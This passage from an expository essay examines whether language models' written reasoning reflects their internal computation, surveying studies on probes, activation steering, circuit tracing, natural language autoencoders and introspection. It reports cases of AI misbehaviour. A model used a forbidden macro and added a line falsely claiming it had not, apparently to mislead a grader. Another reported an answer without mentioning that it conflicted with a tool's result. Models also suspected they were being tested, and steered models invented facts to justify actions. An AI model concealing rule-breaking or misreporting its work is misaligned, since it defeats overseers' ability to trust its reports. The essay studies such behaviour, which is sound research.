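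Peng and colleagues believe that the model learned a confident, direct style that suits a writer who already knows the answer but fails when the answer is unknown. That is plausible, but the training questions came from general chatbot use and contained little comparable mathematics, which may account for much of the fall. They did not use the competition to test a model trained on the same questions with reasoning written forwards. They made that comparison only on a benchmark of general requests, where forward-written reasoning scored 45.2 and backward-written reasoning 44.0. The difference between the backward-writing methods is better evidence that the style matters, because the questions were the same, but the gap between 44.2% and 33.3% is about three problems in a 30-problem competition.

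This kind of training could also give a model the habit Medawar complained about in scientists, in addition to whatever it learns from their papers.

### Toy problems and new theorems

Soon after the letter experiments appeared, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that shifting letters is computation and not reasoning, because the task never offers a choice between approaches or a reason to write "wait" and try something else. Goedecke also objected that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and that Zhao and colleagues never compared models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field.

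The strongest objection is that the letter problems don't involve deciding what to try next, which is a large part of research. The objection about model size is weaker, since Zhao and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested the two larger ones. The comparison with people could even make the models look worse, because a person who had learned both letter operations could easily apply them in the other order.

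By late 2026, much stronger evidence against the mirage had come from mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks every inference in a formal proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards a proof herself, found that OpenAI's relied on a "completely new bizarre code" (an encoding of information, not a program) and a strange recursive construction.

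Six weeks later, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by then nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, though several without one had been retracted.

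These proofs refute the claim that a model's step-by-step text only imitates its training examples and can't support new results. Each proof is step-by-step text that nobody had written before, and Lean would have rejected it if it contained a single invalid inference. The letter models got new combinations of familiar operations wrong 99.99% of the time, so the proofs would still count against the claim even if each small step resembled something in the training data and only the combination was new.

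A defender of the mirage claim could also define "similar to the training data" broadly enough to include the Riemann hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test question lies from a commercial model's training data. Without that measurement, the defender can explain any result by saying the question was familiar enough if the model succeeded and too unfamiliar if it failed.

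The proofs do not show whether a model's text describes the computation behind it. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of how the model came to write it. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, nearly impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and references to earlier work that never explain why that work applies. The theorem is true, but the paper poorly explains where the ideas came from, and mathematicians now have to reconstruct them.

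The models' own reasoning wouldn't settle the matter, because outsiders can't see it in full. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture with what Quanta Magazine (2026) describes as an innovative use of ideas from a distant field. According to the magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with the help of another model, although OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck later said that the company had released the chain of thought.

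### Right for the wrong reasons

In that July 2026 essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sums up what researchers know about written reasoning. It improves results, but it isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and much of it isn't useful, since researchers can remove it without affecting the answer.

The later proofs are consistent with this position, because Mitchell already grants in the first point that the method works. The school problems only partly support the third point, because the text was unnecessary for short problems but needed for long ones.

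Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the school problems with Puduppully, goes further than Mitchell. He suspects that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, many successes come from pairing a model with software that checks its output. Bubeck disagrees and told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance result reasons "like a human would", without Lean. Kambhampati's account could explain how a model finds a candidate step, but it less easily explains the clean model's 20-operation derivations, in which the intermediate values had to be right and no software checked them until the model had finished.

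Mitchell thinks that how much a model's reasoning matters depends on what the model is used for. Biologists rely on AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, without understanding the associations it has learned, because they can test its predictions. For research more generally, Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust a model when its answers are hard to check.

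The enzyme analysis falls somewhere in between. The biologist has no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether four measurements were outliers, but she can refit both models herself in a few minutes. A curve that levels off is the textbook result for an enzyme, so her problem is closer to the short school problems than to the long ones. An agent could easily have named the right curve whatever steps it wrote beforehand, so a correct curve gives her little reason to believe those steps.

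## Measuring when the model settles on its answer

If the enzyme agent could have named the curve without its written steps, its activations may already have contained the answer before it wrote them. Researchers can check this by cutting the reasoning short. They can also train a probe to predict the answer from the activations, which does not alter the run.

### How a probe works

Suppose a network had only two activations instead of thousands, and the biologist recorded both just before the model began to write. In two runs that ended with the curve, the activations were (7, 1) and (5, 3), which average (6, 2). In two runs that ended with the straight line, they were (1, 4) and (3, 6), which average (2, 5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, −3), the direction from the average "line" activations to the average "curve" activations.

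She can then score a new run by the cosine similarity between its activations and this direction. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For activations of (4, 3), it is (4 × 4 − 3 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.28, where the two fives are the lengths of the two arrows. Here are four new runs:

| Activations | Score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
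| (5, 0) | 0.80 | Curve |
| (4, 3) | 0.28 | Line |
| (3, 4) | 0.00 | Curve |
| (0, 5) | −0.60 | Line |

The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen "curve" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "line" run. The "curve" run scores higher in three of the four such pairs in the table, so the AUC is 0.75. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. If 87% of runs ended with the curve, a probe that always predicted the curve would be 87% accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5.

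### Answers readable before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes of this kind for five small models, none of them reasoning models. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and used them to predict the yes-or-no answer the model would give after reasoning. They also replaced the reasoning with dots or a misleading version to test how much the answer depended on it. The ranges below cover the five models.

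| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

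The early answer was hardest to read on the logic task, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. On the anachronism task it was almost perfectly readable, but misleading reasoning still reversed more than half of the answers in every model. So an answer can be readable at the start and still change. Gemma 2 9B shows this even more clearly on the sports questions, where its probe had an AUC of 0.956 but the model changed 52% of its answers when dots replaced the reasoning.

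The probes may also detect something less specific than an answer. When Cox and colleagues translated the probe directions into words, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible". A model that reads about an iPhone at Iwo Jima may represent the scenario as absurd, which on this task is enough to predict its answer. Cox and colleagues argue that such a representation should count as the model's early answer. That seems reasonable for anachronisms but less so for research, where a generalization such as "enzyme activity usually levels off" would correctly predict many conclusions without being a judgment about any particular dataset.

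### Recall questions and graduate-level science

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answers of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, through their chains of thought. They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

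- A probe predicted it from the activations so far.
- They cut the reasoning off and forced the model to answer at once.
- Another language model read the text so far and said which answer it was leaning towards, if any. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

A probe on a single token's activations was right 31.9% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's recall questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore used a probe that combines the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. Its accuracy averaged 88.0% over the whole course of reasoning.

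On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, long before the text reader could predict the answer. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this difference by comparing how fast the accuracy of the probe and the text reader rose. A score of 0 means that they rose at the same rate. The last two columns of the table come from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study. They give the result of stopping the model once the probe was confident enough (95% for DeepSeek-R1) and using the probe's prediction as the answer.

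| Model | Questions | Difference in rate of improvement | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Recall | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Science | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Recall | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The contrast is much larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, whose figure for science is more than half its figure for recall. The probes were trained only on recall questions, which could have made them worse at reading early answers to science questions. But the forced answers needed no training and showed a similar pattern, so the probes' training can't be the whole explanation.

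Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing out deliberation although it is already confident of its answer. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer had been above 90% since the end of the prompt. Goodfire adds that "performative" does not imply deception.

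On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% while the model applied Python 2 syntax. At step 38 the model switched to Python 3, which the question had specified, and both the text and the probe changed to another option. Stopping the run at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

Moments of backtracking or sudden insight were about half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout. This is a smaller difference than the paper's abstract suggests when it says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions, they made up 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed at or above 90% confidence and 4.5% otherwise. Given the overall rate of 3.8%, about one in seven must have come from the consistently confident responses. GPT-OSS-120B's rates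 were 5.3% and 9.6%. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe on recall questions but not on science questions, and the results changed with the size of the time window. A "wait" in a transcript is therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably mark when the model's leaning changed.

### Pushing the activations

A probe may predict an answer from something that is only correlated with it. Steering adds the probe's direction to the activations to test whether the answer changes. In the two-number example, adding (4, −3) to the typical "line" activations (2, 5) gives (6, 2), the typical "curve" activations. If the model then reports the curve, the direction has some influence on its answer.

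Cox and colleagues found that, on questions their models had answered correctly, pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to it, especially in the larger models. The random pushes also flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if they reduced the model to guessing.

The text often changed along with the answer. For example, one steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then drew the conclusion that followed. Cox and colleagues argue that a false premise so well suited to the new answer shows that the model could still reason. That is true of some cases, but another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. In a sample of 200 steered errors, a model judge found 108 with both a false premise and a conclusion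 that didn't follow from it. General confusion was therefore common, although the sample included cases of very strong steering.

Steering had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model tested, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. The direction might correlate with the answer in that model without causing it, or the steering method might be too weak.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, April 2026) reported stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool. Probes predicted the decision before the model had written anything, with an AUC above 0.90 on both benchmarks and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. The prompt itself may explain much of this, because some prompts list no tool, or none that fits the request, and a probe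 could do well by detecting that.

Here is how often steering at the greatest strength reversed the decision, with 100 cases in each cell:

| Benchmark and direction of push | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, against a call | 49% | 18% | 11% |
| When2Call, towards a call | 62% | 29% | 21% |
| BFCL, against a call | 26% | 20% | 58% |
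| BFCL, towards a call | 53% | 27% | 79% |

(The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the lowest rate at full strength is 11%.) A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so these results aren't simply damage from steering the model strongly.

When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 because the volume tool was the one available. Two model judges classified such responses and agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decision towards a call. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. Steering against a call more often produced long hesitation. In one case, the model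 decided not to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton because the user hadn't named the state.

Esakkiraja and colleagues say that the models rationalised decisions imposed on them. This may be right, but they applied the push throughout the reasoning and not only before it. The push may have changed what the model wrote, and the writing may then have led it to call the tool. Qwen3-4B was easier to flip when it reasoned than when it didn't, which would be odd if the text were only decoration. (Longer responses also received more pushes, so this is only a hint.)

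Cox and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. They kept steering the model while it chose its final answer, and they acknowledge that the steering may have acted directly on that choice. Steering in these studies does show that the direction can affect the decision, which a probe alone can't show. To find out whether an early leaning settles the answer, researchers would have to steer the model only before it starts reasoning, then let it reason normally.

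### Checking every step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. At every step, they compared the model's internal commitment to an answer with what it had written. They decoded the activations as if the model had to choose its next token from them, and counted the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 30%. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

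The 61.9% figure is not the share of the time that the text was honest, because both measures follow the correct answer even when the model is heading for a wrong one. A model that writes the correct option while still weighing it also counts as having settled on it. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects, agreement was 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 19.3% for the 14-billion version and 89.7% for the 32-billion version. Such large variation within one model family looks more like a quirk of the measurement than a difference in how the models reason.

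When the two measures disagreed, the most common pattern, at 58.0% of the flagged mismatches, was text that continued while the internal measure barely changed. Li and colleagues call these confabulated steps, and report that the committed answer never changed during such steps in the 314 responses they checked. But steps were given this label because they showed little internal change, so a test that replaced their text is more informative. Replacing these steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps reduced it more. Much of this text was therefore probably unnecessary for the answer, even if one doubts the 61.9% figure.

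A probe used partway through a chain of thought can also detect the word the model is about to write instead of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes at points where a model was about to name a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes predicted the name it was about to write 96.6% of the time, but its eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. If the enzyme agent is about to write "let me consider the curve", a probe may give a strong reading for the curve before the agent has decided anything.

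This doesn't happen everywhere. Using another model and another type of probe, Han and colleagues found that the final answer to MMLU questions was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. That fits the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on recall questions. The confusion is also less of a problem for probes applied before the reasoning, because the model usually isn't about to name an answer then.

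### A decision that appears at the end

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reported nearly the opposite of the tool-use result. Qwen3-8B followed group conversations and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, the AUC for its decision was 0.664, little better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words of the conversation. The AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 one-quarter, one-half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and was 0.976 at the end.

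The evidence for a sudden rise is limited. Each probe read a single token, like the probes that failed on DeepSeek-R1, so it could have missed an earlier decision spread over several tokens. At the end, the model was about to write its decision, so the probe may have detected the upcoming word rather than the decision itself. The data included only 196 cases. The researchers also found a modest early signal in longer, complete conversations.

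The probe reading taken before the reasoning is more convincing. Mendi and Bent trained another version of the model to decide without reasoning, and a probe at the same position predicted its decisions with an AUC of 0.997, so the method could evidently find an early decision when there was one. Reasoning also changed the original model's behaviour. The model spoke up at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 98.9% when it didn't reason.

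The tasks probably account for much of the difference from the tool-use study. It is often obvious whether a prompt lists a suitable tool, but the text of these conversations contained little indication of what the model would decide.

### Guesses, checks and scientific work

When a model's early answer matches its final one, the match doesn't show whether the reasoning in between confirmed the answer or only added a justification. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for guesses that models later abandoned. They stopped three reasoning models after every sentence and forced an answer. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning on average, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

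Before the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B often held one or more confident guesses that it later rejected, and separate attempts at the same maths problem tended to pass through the same guesses. The reasoning in this stretch helped the model reach its answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) likewise stopped small models after each step of school maths problems, and concluded that they worked towards the answer as they wrote.

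After the boundary, the models often rechecked their work without changing the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in this later text, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer 95% of the time. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, it kept its answer 61% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because in the second case the model had to answer at the boundary, with no later text in which to catch the errors. With half of the later numbers altered, it kept its answer only 72% of the time, so the later text could still affect the result. A check that finds no error can also be useful, as when a chemist repeats a titration, gets the same value and has more reason to trust it.

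Scalena and colleagues found that where the boundary fell depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the questions. But they had excluded questions that a model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and difficulty should have its largest effect on those questions. Li and colleagues' two measures agreed on about 78% of steps for the graduate-level science questions, well above average. Agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most, though one planning benchmark accounts for much of that tendency.

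Models seem to settle on an answer early most often when they can recall or recognise it rather than work it out. Scientific work contains both kinds of task. An agent may recognise a standard experiment and lean towards the textbook interpretation from the start, yet need many written steps to trace an anomaly through several analyses. In that case, its account of the routine interpretation deserves more suspicion than its account of the anomaly, even if both are equally fluent.

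Unlike a model taking an exam, a research agent also gets much of its evidence during the run. Before the agent opens the enzyme file, a probe can detect only a leaning based on the request and the model's general knowledge. With an open-weight agent, the biologist could train a probe on many analyses of different datasets, then compare its readings just before and just after the results of the two fits arrive. She could test this with data that rise in a straight line. If the reading moves from the curve to the line when the results arrive, the fits probably changed the agent's leaning. If the reading stays at the curve and the agent reports the curve, its paragraph about comparing the fits probably had little to do with the conclusion.

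## Comparing the written account with the computation inside

A probe may show that the enzyme agent already favoured the curve before the fits arrived, but not how it came to favour it. To check an agent's account of its method, researchers need a description of the computation that doesn't come from the agent's text. Anthropic has published two ways to get one. Circuit tracing identifies which internal parts of the model led to a particular token, and natural language autoencoders turn activations into English.

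### Tracing a single token

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the following steps:

1. Train a substitute for part of the network. A single neuron often does several unrelated jobs, so the substitute uses millions of "features" instead, of which only about a hundred are active at each token.
2. Label the features by reading passages in which each one is active. One might stand for Texas, another for numbers ending in 6.
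3. Run one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the token the model chose. This gives a graph.
4. Prune the graph. This removes about nine-tenths of the features and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds often remain, so researchers group related ones by hand.
5. Suppress or swap features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

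The last step matters because the graph describes the substitute rather than the original model. The researchers' best substitute for a small test model, run by itself, predicted the same next token as the original only half the time on a test that left out the easiest tokens. For each prompt they trace, they add corrections that make the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly, but the two models could still reach the same output in different ways.

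*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

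### How Claude added 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph again had two routes. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other found the exact last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, so the rough estimate and the last digit together give the exact answer.

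When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no such procedure in the graph. They explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that produced a different method.

The explanation is partly right, because the model did use the last digit of 6 + 9. The model gave it after a one-word answer, so it is more like an agent's final report than a chain of thought. If the model had written out the carrying before answering, it might well have used that working to get the answer. But a false account of a method can mislead people about how the method fails. Someone who believed this explanation would look out for 85, the result of forgetting the carry, whereas the model could answer 105 if its estimate of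 the sum was too high.

### Similar text from different computations

Lindsey and colleagues also traced single steps in the same model's chains of thought.

| Step | What the model wrote | What the graph contained | When the user suggested a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | The correct value | A calculation of the square root of 64 | The result stayed the same |
| cos(23423) | A value it said came from a calculator | No sign of a calculation | Not tested |
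| cos(23423), after the user suggested that the final answer was 4 | 0.8 | 4 divided by 5, because the next step was to multiply by 5 | The reasoning ended at the new suggestion |

The model had no calculator. A reader with one would get about 0.755 in radians, so checking the arithmetic would show that the 0.8 was wrong, but not where it came from. The graph shows that the suggestion entered the computation at the intermediate value. If the biologist's remark had led her agent to drop particular data points, a graph might show that influence in the same way.

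Several things limit what these examples can show. The researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. The method takes as given which earlier text the model draws on, so it can't explain why the model used the suggestion at all. If a graph shows no calculation, the method may have missed one. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The evidence in the table's last column is the easiest to repeat because it requires no access to the model's activations.

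### Turning activations into English

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short passages about them. The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the activations. The two train together, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals.

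Suppose the activations at one token are (6, 2), the average over all tokens is (4, 3.5), and the reconstructor returns (5, 2.5). Its squared error is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Guessing the average would give a squared error of 2² + 1.5² = 6.25. The score is 1 − 1.25 ÷ 6.25 = 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

One of their examples resembles a research agent's situation. Claude Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem and a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer, and a circuit trace supported this. Anyone comparing the report with the log would have seen the mismatch, but not the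 reason for it.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model never mentioned in its own text.

The explanations also described the model as suspecting a test more often than its own text did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such explanations at a rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary conversations. A run counted if the explanation for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test, so the percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled.

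Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some explanations by editing them. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the explanation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, the prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The model gave even numbers without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference made odd answers much more common, while steering in a random direction had less effect. That setup was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

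### What the reconstruction score rewards

The explanations contain many false statements. Some are easy to catch because they are about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports accuracy rates for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder of 64% for statements about themes, 28% for names and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for themes, and trust a statement more if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. But they measured accuracy only for statements about the text, and there is no similar record for checking statements about the model's reasoning.

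Šekrst and Geld argue in their October 2026 critique that this problem comes from the training objective. They imagine an explanation that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and "is the model deciding to soften bad news". Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activations. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing, and the score would hardly change. An explanation can therefore score well by identifying a state, even if it misdescribes what the state does.

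An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the critics. The two copies normally begin by training on Claude's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. The experimenters asked Claude for false statements instead. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were judged implausible. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's statements were plausible. Both were built for a small, older model. Claude also kept quoting the final words of the text correctly, even when asked to make everything up, and the autoencoder seems to rely mostly on those words to rebuild the activations. As the critics argue, a largely false description can still score well if it includes a few correct identifying words.

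The editing tests are the best answer to the critique, because they check an explanation against the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reward test shows that a state affected the choice of number, but not that the state was a belief about rewards. It could have been a representation of the instructions, for example. This distinction matters for claims about what a model believes, but it matters less to the biologist, who would mainly want to know whether something carrying her remark had affected the agent's choice. Most statements in these explanations are never tested this way, however, and Šekrst and Geld propose marking untested statements as hypotheses.

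No direct reply to the critique seems to have appeared. The closest is Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026). Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original method. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. But the judge could only check statements against the text, so the study doesn't directly address claims about what a state does.

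Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes closer to what the critics demand. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the autoencoder's explanation to decide whether the square had caused the error. To establish the correct verdict, the researchers removed the square and checked whether the model's answer changed. Scores rose early in training, but neither more training nor the improved design raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions. They cite a finding that autoencoders and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

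They also gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the runs in which it made up a result without saying so. Some explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such explanations could help catch an agent that invents an experiment, but the results varied too much between training runs for them to use this test to compare designs.

### Asking the model about its own state

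Comparing a model's account with its computation would take much less work if the model could report its internal state when asked. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude models that he might inject a "thought", then added activations that represented a concept. In one case he used the difference between the activations for text in capitals and for ordinary text, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it.

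At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one, though a true false-alarm rate of up to 3% could also produce that result. A positive report is therefore strong evidence of an injection in this setup, but a denial is only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model misses 80% of them, a denial lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%. Even when a report is correct, the model may have invented other details, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense".

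Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a similar ability in open models and studied where it comes from. These are their results for Gemma 3 27B.

| Version | Detected an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| After training, with the tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

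Before assistant training, the model was no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there was none. Assistant training taught it to tell the difference, but apparently also to deny having thoughts. Removing the activations associated with refusal made it report far more injections, although it both detected and correctly named only 24.1% of the injected concepts. Adding a small trained component to the network raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. The last two rows use a weaker injection than the one that worked best for the ordinary model.

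Other models did much worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight smaller open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, their reports were no better than chance, with a pooled AUC of 0.5007. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, a probe detected them with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the information was present in those models. A model trained to report such changes got all 200 test cases right. The difference from Macar and colleagues' results may be due to model size, the kind of change or how the question was asked. *Latent Introspection* found that explaining the mechanism in the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

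Even a model that could reliably report an injected concept might not be able to explain its conclusions. An explanation such as "I chose the curve because it fits better" makes a claim about causes, which people also get wrong, whereas reporting that "bread" is active only describes a state. The addition example suggests that a model can fluently describe one method while using another internally.

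### Applying these methods to a long analysis

Suppose the enzyme agent's transcript is 20,000 tokens long. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each position it explains, so explaining every position at just one layer would take about 10 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explaining every position impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Sampling takes less compute but can easily miss things. If the agent's decision to drop four measurements takes up 100 tokens, 50 random positions have about a 22% chance of including any of those tokens. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the sampled explanations mentioned a test less often than the model's own writing did, so reading the transcript would have turned up more mentions.

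Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over stretches of up to 256 tokens, which would reduce the job to 79 explanations. This worked well for inventions that ran through a whole passage, but badly for information concentrated at a single token. They also found that Claude Opus 4.8 guessed facts about the text's author much more accurately from the text alone than Qwen did with the autoencoder's help. Having a stronger model read the transcript may therefore be a better first step than examining activations.

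The biologist would also need access to the activations, which companies don't normally provide for commercial models. Anthropic has released autoencoders for several open models. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the preparatory stage.

She could still investigate one important sentence if the agent's weights were open. If the agent wrote "the curve fits better", she could trace the word "curve" to see whether it depended mainly on the fit statistics or on her remark. She could then suppress the features linked to the remark and check whether the agent still wrote "curve". If it didn't, she would know that those features had influenced that word in that run. An unchanged word would be harder to interpret, because the remark might have influenced the agent earlier, for instance when it chose which points to drop, or through features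 that the trace missed.

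## How much a transcript should change a reader's mind

Most people who read an agent's transcript can't trace its features or rerun it fifty times. They can still treat the text as evidence in the ordinary sense. A statement in a transcript supports a hypothesis to the extent that the agent would be likelier to write it if the hypothesis were true. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false).

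The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the statement should change nobody's mind, however well written it is.

### A mention and a silence

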